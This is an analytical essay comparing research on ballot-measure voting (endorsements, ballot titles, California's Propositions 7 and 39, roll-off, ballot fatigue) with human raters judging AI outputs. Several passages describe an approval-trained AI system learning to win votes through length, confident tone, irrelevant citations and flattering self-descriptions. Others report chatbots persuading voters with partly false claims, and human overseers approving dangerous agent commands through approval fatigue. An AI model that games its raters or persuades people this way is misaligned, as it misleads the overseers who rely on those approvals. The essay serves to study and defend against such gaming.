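Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory, where participants earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden die rolls decided whether the adviser knew the result and whether the adviser gained when participants were right or when they were wrong. In some rounds the experimenters added a fine for lying or a chance of verification. Lupia concluded from these and similar experiments that people can choose competently without knowing the details. In a survey of 1,464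 people, he and McCubbins also attributed opinions on prison spending to one of two well-known talk-show hosts. Whether respondents followed the host depended on how much they thought he knew and how often they agreed with him. Sharing the host's ideology mattered through its effect on these two factors.

### California's Proposition 7

The laboratory participants heard the advice just before they chose, whereas voters have to come across an endorsement and remember it in the voting booth. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, did the most to cast doubt on whether voters do this. It examined Proposition 7, a 2008 California measure that would have required utilities to generate half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Supporters spent almost $10 million, and opponents, led by the electricity companies, spent almost $30 million.

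Student volunteers interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego. Early in the interview they asked whether the voter favoured a substantial increase in renewable power even if it meant higher electricity rates. Later they asked how she had voted and tested her on two facts, the 50% requirement printed on the ballot she had just marked and the lack of any limit on increases in electricity bills, and on one cue, the utilities' opposition.

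Only 2.4% of respondents answered all three questions correctly, and about 34% answered none, though the sample was far better educated than the city as a whole. 26.4% reported a vote that conflicted with their stated preference. This was much more common among those who favoured renewable energy, 35.7% of whom voted no, than among those who didn't, 12.5% of whom voted yes.

As in 1988, voters who knew the cue voted much like voters who knew the facts. But Burnett and colleagues found that neither group voted in line with their preferences more often than voters who knew neither the facts nor the cue. On this measure, knowledge apparently didn't help voters turn their preferences into votes, though Lupia had assumed it would.

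The study was too small to rule out a real benefit, since fewer than 25 people knew all three answers. Among supporters of renewable energy, the statistical model predicted a consistent vote from 61.9% of those who knew all three answers and 35.9% of those who knew both facts but not the cue, and even a gap that large could have been due to chance. Voters may also have used a fact or an endorsement to decide weeks earlier and then forgotten it, in which case they would have failed the test despite voting with good information.

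Burnett and colleagues also mention a more basic objection, that Proposition 7 may have been bad policy. A voter who wanted more renewable energy could then have voted no because she understood the measure well, and the supporters of renewable energy who voted yes would be the ones who made the mistake. More educated voters, and those who knew more about politics in general, were more likely to vote no, which fits this reading. The interviews can't settle the matter because they recorded what voters wanted in general, not what they would have thought of this measure had they understood it. In the same way, a resident who wants a secure water supply may have good reasons to reject a particular reservoir, and an AI developer who compared her vote with her stated aims would wrongly record a mistake.

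### Which endorsements voters know and use

In *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, Burnett and McCubbins (2013) asked whether knowing an endorsement moved people in the direction it should, given what they thought of the endorser. They studied three measures from 2012: a North Carolina constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, a change to California's limits on legislators' terms, and a California tobacco tax. Their two surveys had 1,066 and 1,165 respondents. They matched people who knew an endorsement with similar people who didn't, and estimated the probability of a yes vote in each group.

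| Endorsement | Respondent's view of the endorser | Yes if she knew | Yes if she didn't | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Obama against the marriage ban | Approves | 12.9% | 35.3% | Yes |
| President Obama against the marriage ban | Disapproves | 70.4% | 53.0% | Yes |
| Governor Perdue against the marriage ban | Approves | 52.1% | 50.6% | No |
| Republican Party against the tobacco tax | Positive | 29.2% | 83.6% | Yes |
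| Republican Party against the tobacco tax | Negative | 74.8% | 61.6% | No |
| American Heart Association for the tobacco tax | Positive | 70.8% | 49.4% | Yes |
| League of Women Voters for the new term limits | Positive | 86.9% | 86.0% | No |

Seven of 15 such tests showed a clear effect, and some of the effects were very large. But even an endorsement that could move a voter by 50 points has no effect if she hasn't heard of it, and many respondents didn't know the endorsements. Of the ten that the surveys asked about, only two were familiar to a majority, and the share who knew each one ranged from 20% to 66%.

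Some of the large effects may also be overstated. A respondent who likes the Republican Party and dislikes the tobacco tax might correctly guess that the party dislikes it too. The survey would then count her as someone who knew the endorsement, although she had guessed it from her own opinion of the tax.

Burnett and McCubbins mainly criticize the hundreds of scholars who cite Lupia as if he had shown that voters routinely make up for ignorance with cues. Lupia had warned that cues work only under certain conditions. Burnett and McCubbins propose making those conditions more common by printing endorsements on the ballot, where every voter would see them. According to related experiments, this would also weaken the effect of slanted wording.

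### Taking an opponent for a friend

Printed endorsements would help only voters who know what the endorsers want. *Heuristic Projection* (Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz, 2023) tested whether Americans know this about interest groups. Its 3,178 respondents each placed two groups, out of the 45 largest by campaign receipts, on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40% of the answers were "don't know". People were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal.

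The mistakes also reflected people's own politics. Asked about the same 45 groups, liberals most often called them liberal, moderates called them moderate and conservatives called them conservative. Broockman and colleagues call this heuristic projection. When people don't know what a group stands for, they tend to assume it agrees with them.

In two further surveys of nearly 4,000 people each, respondents guessed how their representative in Congress had voted on a set of bills, some after seeing how a real interest group had rated the representative. In the first survey, people who saw no rating guessed 68% of the votes correctly. Seeing a relevant rating lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in the first survey and raised it by 1.7 points in the second. The ratings had a larger effect on how much people thought their representative agreed with them. In the first survey, people who saw a favourable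 rating thought they agreed with their representative on an average of 0.36 more bills, out of eight or nine, than people who saw an unfavourable one. Favourable ratings also raised support for the representative, whether or not the group shared the respondent's views.

Broockman and colleagues tested ratings of politicians, not endorsements of ballot measures. They also point out that a competitive campaign might correct such mistakes. If a ballot measure has a funded campaign on the other side, that campaign has a reason to reveal who is behind a friendly-sounding committee. The 2012 results are mixed on this point. People who disliked President Obama moved away from his position, but people who disliked the Republican Party showed no clear reaction to its stand on either California measure.

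In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a voter who projects her own views onto an unfamiliar group assumes without evidence that it probably shares her interests (a high c). She then meets the conditions for being persuaded but not those for voting well. This also explains why insurers would want to fund a group that sounds like a consumers' association.

### What raters of AI output go by

Raters of AI output rarely see an endorsement from any group. Instead, they use some of the answer's visible features as cues to its quality.

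Length is the best documented of these. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings, although the survey of what participants valued hadn't asked about it. Answers that were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) longer scored 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for the same increase in relevance to the question.

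Choosing the longer answer can work well, but it will mislead raters once somebody lengthens the bad answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs deliberately written at different levels of quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, but the human judges chose it only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done much better by ignoring the content and picking the longer text. The researchers then made the weaker outputs longer than the excellent ones and collected 300 more judgments. They interpreted the results as compatible with judges responding more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was.

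Raters also respond to accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that judged accuracy affected users' choice of answer more than any other feature, mostly because users avoided very inaccurate answers. Given a perfectly accurate answer and an otherwise identical one that scored 7 for accuracy, a typical user who accepted either would pick the first only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. Training on such votes would teach a system to avoid gross errors, but it would reward longer answers more than correcting the last few mistakes. Those remaining mistakes can be serious. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were longer, and that preference was associated with lower quality on the criteria most critical to safety.

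The evidence on confident tone is thinner. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that users may favour longer and more confident answers when the information is no better, but it doesn't measure the effect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cautious wording made almost no difference to ratings, though refusals and disclaimers lowered them by about 2 points. But in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans, and for some participants they coloured the text to show how certain the AI system was of each part. The colouring reduced trust even when it marked some passages as highly certain. A system that honestly shows its uncertainty would therefore risk losing approval.

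### Citations that support nothing

A citation ought to be a better cue than length or tone, because it points to an outside source that a rater can check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who had put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and chosen the answer they preferred. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 in predicting the vote, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.273. A reward model fitted to these votes would therefore reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

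These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But two experiments support the same conclusion. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links raised trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Random citations still raised trust, though less than valid ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

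Few people check the citations in an answer. In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%, even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several commercial chatbots opened or hovered over references less than 25% of the time on every system, and were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

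Expert raters had different preferences from Search Arena's users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyses 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. These raters slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources. But an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and greater length gave no advantage. In a much smaller set of comparisons, annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The 102 researchers differed from Search Arena's users in expertise, access to sources and the questions they judged, so it isn't clear which of these explains their different preferences.

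### Do these cues meet the conditions?

Suppose the AI system's water plan cites a hydrology report to show that the reservoir will fill in a dry year. The system may well know more about reservoirs than any resident, so Lupia and McCubbins's condition on knowledge is fairly easy to meet. But a citation is poor evidence of knowledge when an irrelevant one impresses people just as much.

The condition on shared interests is much harder to meet. A system trained only to win approval is rewarded when residents vote yes, whether or not the plan is good for them. It would recommend the plan in either case, so its recommendation can't move a sensible resident from 50%. But if she projects her own interests onto the system, she may still assume that it shares them.

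Penalties and verification could make up for this, but only if somebody checks often enough. Suppose an irrelevant citation raises a plan's approval by 5 percentage points among residents who don't check it and lowers it by 30 points among those who do. If 10% check, the citation still raises overall approval by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30, or 1.5 points. It lowers overall approval only if more than one resident in seven checks. The developer can instead use software to compare citations with their sources, as Miroyan and colleagues did, and penalize the ones that fail during training. No comparable check exists for a confident tone. Effort isn't a useful signal either, because an AI system needs almost none to write a plan or to add another page or ten more citations.

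The insurers' position was useful in 1988 because the sponsors of a rival measure couldn't write it. By contrast, the system that residents are judging controls the length, tone and citations of its plans. A developer could give raters something closer to a ballot cue by asking outside groups, such as the tenants' union and an association of water engineers, to take positions on each plan. Because people often misjudge unfamiliar groups, the developer would also have to explain what each group wants. This might work for a few hundred plans, but during training the reward model scores millions that no union or engineer has seen, and it has to score those from the system's text alone.

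## How far do wording and argument decide the vote?

A city could accurately title the same water plan "Secures the city's water supply" or "Borrows money and raises charges for a new reservoir". A resident who fully understood the plan would vote the same way under either title, so if changing the title changes the result, some votes fail the informed-choice standard. Researchers measure the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of one proposal and comparing how they vote.

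### Experiments with ballot titles

The political scientists Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann asked 828 people to vote on a ban on same-sex marriage. Some saw the title "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" and others saw "Protect Marriage". About 39% voted yes under the first title and slightly more than 50% under the second, according to The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*. That gap of about 12 percentage points would have changed the result. The title strongly affected people with no college education but had little or no effect on those who had been to college.

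Participants could also abstain, and Hastings and Cann found that the titles mostly affected whether people voted at all, not which side they took. To see how this can happen, suppose 100 people vote under the first title, 39 yes and 61 no. If 23 of the no voters leave the question blank under the second title, the yes side has 39 votes out of 77, or about 51%, though nobody has changed sides. A reward model fitted only to yes and no votes would treat this as a 12-point rise in the proposal's popularity. A developer who also records blanks can tell whether a new description won people over or only discouraged opponents. (Hard-to-read text makes people leave questions blank too.)

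Those two titles were deliberately very different, and many states ban argumentative titles, but subtler changes still have an effect. Barber, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, found that mentioning the status quo in the ballot text changed approval by 5 to 8 points, with the largest effect on the least informed people.

Other information can reduce the effect of slanted wording on voters. In the summer of 2010, 6,101 Americans took part in a survey experiment on two measures, one about same-sex marriage and one about public funding for abortion. The researchers randomly varied the ballot text and showed some participants endorsements from prominent interest groups. The wording shifted votes enough to affect an election, but it had much less effect on people who saw the endorsements. In a smaller experiment in 2012, only 6% of participants clicked on a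 clearly visible link to the full measure just below the summary.

A specific description can also win votes. Braidwood (2018), in *You Want to Spend My Money How?*, found that support for a tax rose substantially when the ballot question gave more detail about how the money would be spent. People also became more certain about where it would go. They may be right to prefer a tax with a known purpose, but only if the detail binds whoever spends the money.

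California's official titles for 2026, listed in *General Election* (Johnson, 2026), vary in this way. Proposition 3 extends a tax on high incomes, and its title begins with "permanent funding for schools and health care". Proposition 40 taxes billionaires, also mainly to pay for health care, but its title is "Imposes one-time tax on certain taxpayers".

A title may matter less when a clear description follows it. Ballotpedia's *2026 ballot measure polls* (2026) includes two versions of an Idaho poll question about abortion rights. They were identical except that one gave the measure's title, the "Reproductive Freedom and Privacy Act". Support was 60.5% with the title and 58.9% without it. With only about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference, but the comparison could also miss a real effect of 5 points.

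Gaps are much larger between polls by different organisations. In two Utah polls about abolishing the state's independent redistricting commission, 32% and 29% were opposed, and more than 40% had no opinion. A third poll, sponsored by the group Better Boundaries, asked instead about the 2018 initiative that had created the commission, and described it as also banning gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In that poll, 64% supported the initiative and 18% were undecided. The polls sampled different people, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but people without an opinion probably formed one based on the question.

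A ballot title moved the result on same-sex marriage by 12 points, even though most people already have a view on the issue. Wording might matter even more for a water plan, because few people have a view on how to finance a reservoir.

### A new title for Proposition 39

California's Proposition 39, on the November 2026 ballot, would have required in-person voters to show government-issued identification and mail voters to write the last four digits of an identification number on the envelope. Carl DeMaio, a Republican state legislator, put the measure on the ballot with his political group.

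While supporters were collecting signatures, the measure's official title was "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". In July the attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, changed it to "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification" for the ballot.

Supporters sued to get the old title back. Their lawyer, Columbo (2026), argued in *Petitioners Reply in Support of Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* that the new title was wrong for most voters, because more than 80% of Californians vote by mail and writing four digits on an envelope is not presenting identification. He added that California already refuses to count a mail ballot whose signature doesn't match the one on file, yet nobody describes that rule as prohibiting citizens from voting.

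In *Californians for Voter ID, Yes on 39, et al. vs Weber* (2026), Sacramento County Superior Court Judge Jennifer Rockwell rejected the challenge. Under California law, the attorney general has "considerable latitude" in writing a title, and a court may change it only on clear and convincing proof that it is false, misleading or otherwise breaks the election code. Rockwell found the new title accurate. She reasoned that someone without identification could not vote in person, and that casting a ballot officials won't count is not voting in the usual sense. She considered the earlier title irrelevant because the law allows the two to differ.

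Columbo's comparison with signature checks is good, but it mainly shows that Bonta chose an unflattering description. Rockwell had to decide whether the title was true, not how many votes the measure would lose because of it. The old title was also accurate, and a voter who saw only one of the two titles could reasonably have formed a very different impression of the measure.

### Did the new title defeat the measure?

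About 60% of California voters rejected Proposition 39, a voter ID proposal, with 49% of the votes counted (Lathan, 2026, *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal*). But more than 80% of Americans support voter identification in some national polls (Lucas, 2026, *California Bucks National Trend as Voter ID Initiative Faces Uphill Fight*), and North Carolina approved a photo ID amendment on the same day as California's vote (Henderson, 2026, *Voter ID Results*).

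Two polls from the University of California, Berkeley, seem to show that changing the measure's title turned majority support into majority opposition. In April, 56% of registered voters supported the measure and 39% opposed it, according to the Berkeley IGS Poll's *Tabulations from an April 2026 Poll of California Voter Opinions on Democracy* (2026). In August, after the title changed, 42% supported it and 51% opposed it, according to NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026).

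But support had been almost as low before the change. In March, KALW (2026) reported a Berkeley poll in which 44% of likely voters were in favour and 45% against. The April figure was higher, probably in part because it included many people who seldom vote. Support in April was 50% among regular voters and 62% among everyone else.

The campaign was also under way by August. Democratic leaders opposed the measure in unison, and Lucas reports that 80% of Democrats were against it, up from 59% in April. Republican support barely moved, from 92% to 93%. This pattern could result from party leaders' opposition or from a title that alarmed only people who weren't already committed.

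McCormick (2026), in *New CA Poll*, reported a later poll in which the measure led by 43% to 40%, with 17% undecided. The poll was taken in late September and early October, well after Bonta had changed the title. The undecided voters were mostly Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents. If they had all voted no, the measure would have lost by 57% to 43%, close to the actual result.

Support was between 42% and 44% in March, August and early October, but this doesn't show that the new title had little effect, because support might have risen without it. The 2008 vote on California's Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage, doesn't settle the question either. The attorney general retitled the measure so that it began "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry". Supporters sued and lost, but voters passed the measure with 52%. To estimate the effect of the 2026 title, a pollster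 would have had to show the old and new titles to randomly chosen groups at the same time.

Wolffe reported in *Voter ID will be on the November ballot* that support in the April poll also fell within a single questionnaire, from 56% to 39%, once respondents had more context about the measure's sponsor and opponents. The table shows the change by party registration.

| Voters | Supported the measure at first | Later called it the right approach |
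|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 39% |
| Republicans | 92% | 86% |
| Neither party | 57% | 39% |
| Democrats | 35% | 13% |

The later question identified the measure's sponsor, DeMaio, as a Republican. It also gave an argument, attributed to California Democrats, that voter ID was part of President Trump's agenda to stop Latino, Asian American and Black voters without current documents from voting. Naming DeMaio and his party is a cue, and so is mentioning Trump. Instead of supporting or opposing the measure, respondents now had to call it the right approach because elections need more protection against fraud, or the wrong approach because it would stop some eligible citizens from voting. Neither answer fitted someone who favoured voter ID for another reason.

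It matters which of these changes lowered support. If Democrats turned against the measure because of its sponsor, the drop in support is weak evidence about the measure's merits. If they hadn't realised that eligible people might lose their vote, they learned something relevant from the argument. The pollsters could have separated the two effects by randomly assigning respondents to see the sponsor, the argument, both or neither, and then asking everyone the original question again.

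### What campaign money buys

Campaigns pay for argument on a much larger scale, and their record looks mixed. Supporters of Proposition 39 raised $37 million and lost. Insurers supplied most of the money in California's 1988 insurance campaigns, but the only measure that passed was Proposition 103, which they opposed. Opponents of the 2008 renewable energy measure spent three times as much as its supporters and won. Many political scientists concluded from results like these that money can defeat a measure but does little to pass one.

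De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, argued that this conclusion confuses cause and effect. Sponsors spend more when they expect to lose, so heavy spending in favour of a measure often accompanies defeat even if the spending wins votes. They analysed California measures from 1976 to 2004 using instrumental variables, a statistical method designed to isolate differences in spending that don't result from a measure's popularity. They found that spending in favour of an initiative substantially raised its chance of passing and spending against it lowered that chance.

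### Arguing with a chatbot

An AI system can discuss its plan with each resident individually, which even a rich campaign can do with only a small share of voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Massachusetts residents discuss a real ballot measure to legalise psychedelics with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. The conversations had a large effect on support. In related experiments on national elections, chatbots moved people towards opposing candidates. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false.

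Persuasion isn't necessarily bad under the informed-choice standard. If a chatbot tells a resident that leaks waste a fifth of the city's water and she then supports the repairs, her vote may have improved. But chatbots can persuade people in either direction, so a resident's yes after such a conversation is weak evidence that the plan is good for her, unless somebody has checked both the facts she heard and the ones the chatbot left out.

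In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI also beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is a better test of persuasion than a survey answer because it costs the donor money.

But AI doesn't always persuade people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

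The small covert effect is reassuring about slow manipulation through everyday chat, but much less so about approval votes, which resemble the open conversation. The resident knows which plan she is judging, has the system's case for it in front of her, and votes soon afterwards. The effect doesn't have to last either, because the developer will already have recorded her yes if she changes her mind a week later.

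### Who should describe the plan

In Hastings and Cann's experiment, changing the title raised approval from 39% to 51%, as much as a real improvement to the proposal might have. That increase raises a reward model's score by about 0.49. In the earlier example, adding the factory's unpopular exemption from water charges lowered the score by 0.9, so a better title could make up for more than half of that loss. With the penalty for moving, β, set at 0.1, a trained system would propose the plan with the better title about 130 times as often as the identical plan with the worse one. A system that writes its own descriptions can learn such wording through training, without anyone intending it to.

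The obvious protection is to have someone else write the description. States do this for ballot measures, but the writer isn't always neutral. In California, the title is written by an elected attorney general, whose party may be campaigning against the measure. Colorado and Michigan use boards instead.

California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst also explains each measure in the official voter guide. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 39* (2026) says that under a yes vote, voters would have to give additional identifying information each time they vote, while under a no vote, a signature would continue to establish who they are. This is plainer than either official title and also tells readers what the status quo is. The analysis mentions the free identification card that the state would have had to provide, which the attorney general's summary left out. It also explains that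 the cost, up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, would be less than a quarter of 1% of the state's general budget. But the analysis appears under the attorney general's title, and voters have to read several pages to learn all this.

A developer could likewise ask a person, or a separate AI model that isn't rewarded for approval, to describe the water plan. That writer should also describe what the city would have without the plan, so that the proposing system can't make the status quo sound worse than it is. This would remove flattering titles and one-sided emphasis. It would not reveal a problem that the proposing system had left out of the plan, unless the writer knew enough about reservoirs to notice the omission.

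Printing the views of supporters and opponents has the best experimental support, because endorsements greatly weakened the effect of wording in the 2010 experiment. California already does this on its ballots. Below the title of Proposition 39, the ballot listed the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association as a supporter and the League of Women Voters of California as an opponent. But these lists are only useful when somebody takes an interest in the measure. Propositions 1, 2, 5 and 37 had no listed opponents, and Proposition 5, on recall elections, had no listed supporters either. Most plans from an AI system would be more like Proposition 5, with no organised group on either side.

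The effect of giving people arguments from both sides is harder to evaluate. Between its two questions about support, the April poll summarised the case for and against voter ID in similar detail. Afterwards, 37% said they were more likely to support it, 35% said they were more likely to oppose it and 24% reported no effect. The responses roughly balanced out overall, but not within each party: 77% of Republicans said they were more likely to support voter ID, while 53% of Democrats said they were more likely to oppose it. People may be poor judges of what changed their minds, and the pollsters didn't repeat the original question. Still, the answers suggest that balanced arguments may keep a description from shifting the overall result without making individual votes better informed.

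Courts offer a last check on ballot wording, and judges sometimes change it. In Santa Ana, California, the city council's ballot question on letting noncitizens vote in city elections singled out noncitizens who were taxpayers and parents. LAist's *Judge orders Santa Ana to remove 'flawed' language from ballot measure* reports that a judge found the phrase partial and ordered it removed. But a court that defers to the drafter may accept an accurate title that favours one side, as the Proposition 39 ruling shows. That case took nine days from filing to decision and covered only one title. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a reviewer who can strike out misleading sentences. Automatic checks could cover far more descriptions than a person could, but they would be better at finding false statements than at judging emphasis.

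Election officials have to give every voter the same ballot text, but a developer can describe one plan in two ways, show each version to a random group of raters and compare the results. With a thousand people in each group, a gap of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the gap is large, the developer could average the two results or discard them, to avoid rewarding the system for whichever description happened to do better.

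## What do people do when they do not understand the proposal?

A resident may not understand the water plan even when it is described fairly. She may not know how to judge whether a reservoir is worth its cost, and the groups she trusts may not have taken a position. Voters in her situation tend to leave the question blank or vote no to be safe. People who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or sending messages, more often approve proposals they don't understand.

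Many voters first learn of a measure in the voting booth. Barth, Burnett and Parry surveyed more than 1,500 Arkansas adults shortly before the 2014 and 2016 elections. More than half didn't expect any measures on the ballot, and half of those who did couldn't name a single issue (The Journalist's Resource, *Ballot measures*, 2022). Measures are also hard to read. The average measure between 1997 and 2007 took 17.1 years of schooling to understand fully, about a year more than a four-year college degree requires (Fahey, Weissert and Uttermark, *Extra, Extra, (Don't) Roll-Off About It! Newspaper Endorsements for Ballot Measures*, 2018).

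### Leaving the question blank

Roll-off is the share of people who cast a ballot but leave a given measure blank. Researchers often estimate it by comparing the votes on a measure with the votes in the race at the top of the ballot. If 1,000 people vote for governor and 850 of them vote on the water plan, roll-off is 15%. Reilly and Richey found in 2011 that more complex measures have higher roll-off. Measures from the legislature also generally have higher roll-off than citizens' initiatives, which tend to be better known.

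It is hard to say how many voters don't understand the measures they vote on. Bowler's *Information availability and information use in ballot proposition contests* cites a 2010 survey in which 67% of California voters agreed that the wording of initiatives was too complicated and confusing. But when pollsters described 34 measures to Californians in language close to the ballot's, only about 14% on average said they didn't know how they would vote. Bowler concludes that critics overstate how hard voters find these decisions.

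Both findings can be true, because a person can find a text confusing and still choose an answer. Answering doesn't show that they understood the measure. They may have reacted to a title, as many of Hastings and Cann's participants did. Some people also skip a question because they don't care about it. Just under 20% of voters in the 2010 survey said at least one of four measures on that year's ballot was "not at all important" to them.

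### Voting no to be safe

Voters who don't understand a measure may vote against it, which political scientists call a defensive no. Bowler and Donovan explained this in 1998 as a way to avoid risk, because a voter who can't tell what a new law would do at least knows roughly what life is like without it. Or people may look first for reasons to say yes, and a confused or tired voter finds fewer.

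Shulman and colleagues (2022) tested how the difficulty of the text affects votes. They recruited 240 registered voters in Ohio to vote at a computer on little-known measures from other states' ballots, with 40 measures in one experiment and 24 in another. They scored each text by how many of its words were in common use. The University of Florida's summary of the work, *Yes, No, or No Idea?*, reports that people found texts with more common words easier to read and were more likely to support them. When a text puzzled them, they tended to vote no or abstain. The proposed explanation is that readers mistake the ease of reading for a good feeling about the proposal.

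The votes in the laboratory also resembled the real results. The Journalist's Resource reports that 85% of the 40 measures passed both in the experiment and at the polls, as did 87.5% of the 24. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because predicting that every measure would pass would have been right at least as often. The easy and difficult texts also described different measures, and a measure in everyday words may propose something simpler or more familiar. The results fit the idea that easy wording wins votes, but a firmer test would present the same measure in both easy and difficult words.

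Opponents seem able to exploit uncertainty. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021) gave some people a short argument for a measure, others a short argument against it, and a third group no argument. They surveyed 956 Massachusetts voters in 2012 and 1,000 adults nationwide in 2013, covering six issues. Arguments against a measure cut support by about 9 to 24 percentage points, while arguments in favour had much less effect. On a hypothetical abortion measure, for instance, the argument against raised opposition by 9.8 points, but the argument in favour raised support by less than 1 point.

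The arguments against a measure worked best on issues that take effort to understand, such as whether a legislature should need a supermajority to change the budget. This makes sense if confused voters are looking for safety, because they can justify voting no with one plausible danger but need some confidence in the whole proposal to vote yes. A sentence about the cost of the reservoir might therefore sway more residents than a sentence about droughts.

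Advice from a trusted source can reduce defensive no votes without getting more people to vote on a measure. Fahey and colleagues studied 79 constitutional amendments in Florida from 1994 to 2014, comparing counties whose main newspaper endorsed an amendment with counties whose newspaper opposed it. Counties with an endorsement had about 4.4% fewer no votes, a difference that could decide the outcome in a state where the average amendment won 58% and needed 60% to pass. Endorsements had little effect on how many voters skipped the measure. Fahey and colleagues suggest that people who skip measures also don't look for advice in newspapers.

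Newspapers may also endorse amendments that local people already like, so endorsements may not have caused some of the 4.4%. The Florida results still suggest that blanks and no votes are different kinds of response. The correlation between them across amendments was only 0.04, so the amendments many people skipped were not especially likely to be the ones many people opposed.

### Do voters tire as they go down the ballot?

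A long ballot might also tire voters, an effect economists call choice fatigue. In California from 1958 to 2014, approval fell by about half a percentage point with each step down the ballot. That decline doesn't by itself show fatigue, because for most of that time state law put the legislature's proposals ahead of citizens' initiatives. Voters passed 72% of the legislature's proposals and 37% of citizens' initiatives, so approval would have fallen down the ballot even if nobody had been tired. To measure fatigue, researchers have to separate the effect of a measure's position from the effect of its content.

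Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) measured the effect of ballot position in San Diego County. State propositions came after the candidate races, and some precincts had more races than others, so the same proposition appeared further down the ballot in some precincts. In elections from 1992 to 2002, they found that a lower position led to more blanks and more no votes. Each step down lowered a proposition's approval by about 0.12 percentage points. Propositions had 27 contests above them on average, which lowered approval by about 3.2 points. They calculated that 24 propositions, or 6% of the total, failed but would have passed at the top of the ballot.

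Texas provides a cleaner experiment because the state has assigned propositions their ballot positions by lottery since 1986. Across 240 propositions from 1986 to 2015, the correlation between position and approval was −0.01, although propositions lower on the ballot should do worse if fatigue matters.

California's Field Poll covered 242 ballot measures between 1958 and 2014. It usually left out some of the measures on the ballot and often changed the order, so its last poll before each election gives an estimate of a measure's popularity that doesn't depend on its ballot position. Measures did about 6 points worse at the election than in that poll, but those lower on the ballot didn't clearly lose more. The estimated extra loss was 0.07 points for each position further down the ballot, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.17.

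The San Diego estimate of 0.12 falls within that range, so the statewide polls don't contradict it. The studies also measure different things. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated the effect of moving the whole block of propositions below more candidate races, while the Texas lottery shuffles propositions within the block. A voter who has worked through 27 contests may already be tired at the first proposition and not noticeably more tired at the eighth.

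The length of the ballot may matter more than the order. With each additional proposition on a ballot, approval of every proposition on it is about 0.4 points lower in Texas and 0.3 points lower in California. But states don't set ballot length at random, and a long ballot may include weaker measures. Selb's study of Swiss referendums is better evidence that long ballots impair judgment. It found that people's votes became less consistent on longer ballots.

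A developer who asks lay raters about AI plans could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving each rater randomly chosen plans in random order. Fatigue would still lower overall approval, but about equally for all plans.

### Approving without reading

AI agents often ask permission before they act, and a user may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, developed approval fatigue, where they stopped paying close attention to what they approved, and accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

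Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The false approval rate, the share of bad proposals that people approve, is more revealing. To estimate it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The experimenters replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, which is a false approval rate of 86%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

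The experiment supported Anthropic's decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so this doesn't explain why testers refused fewer commands later.

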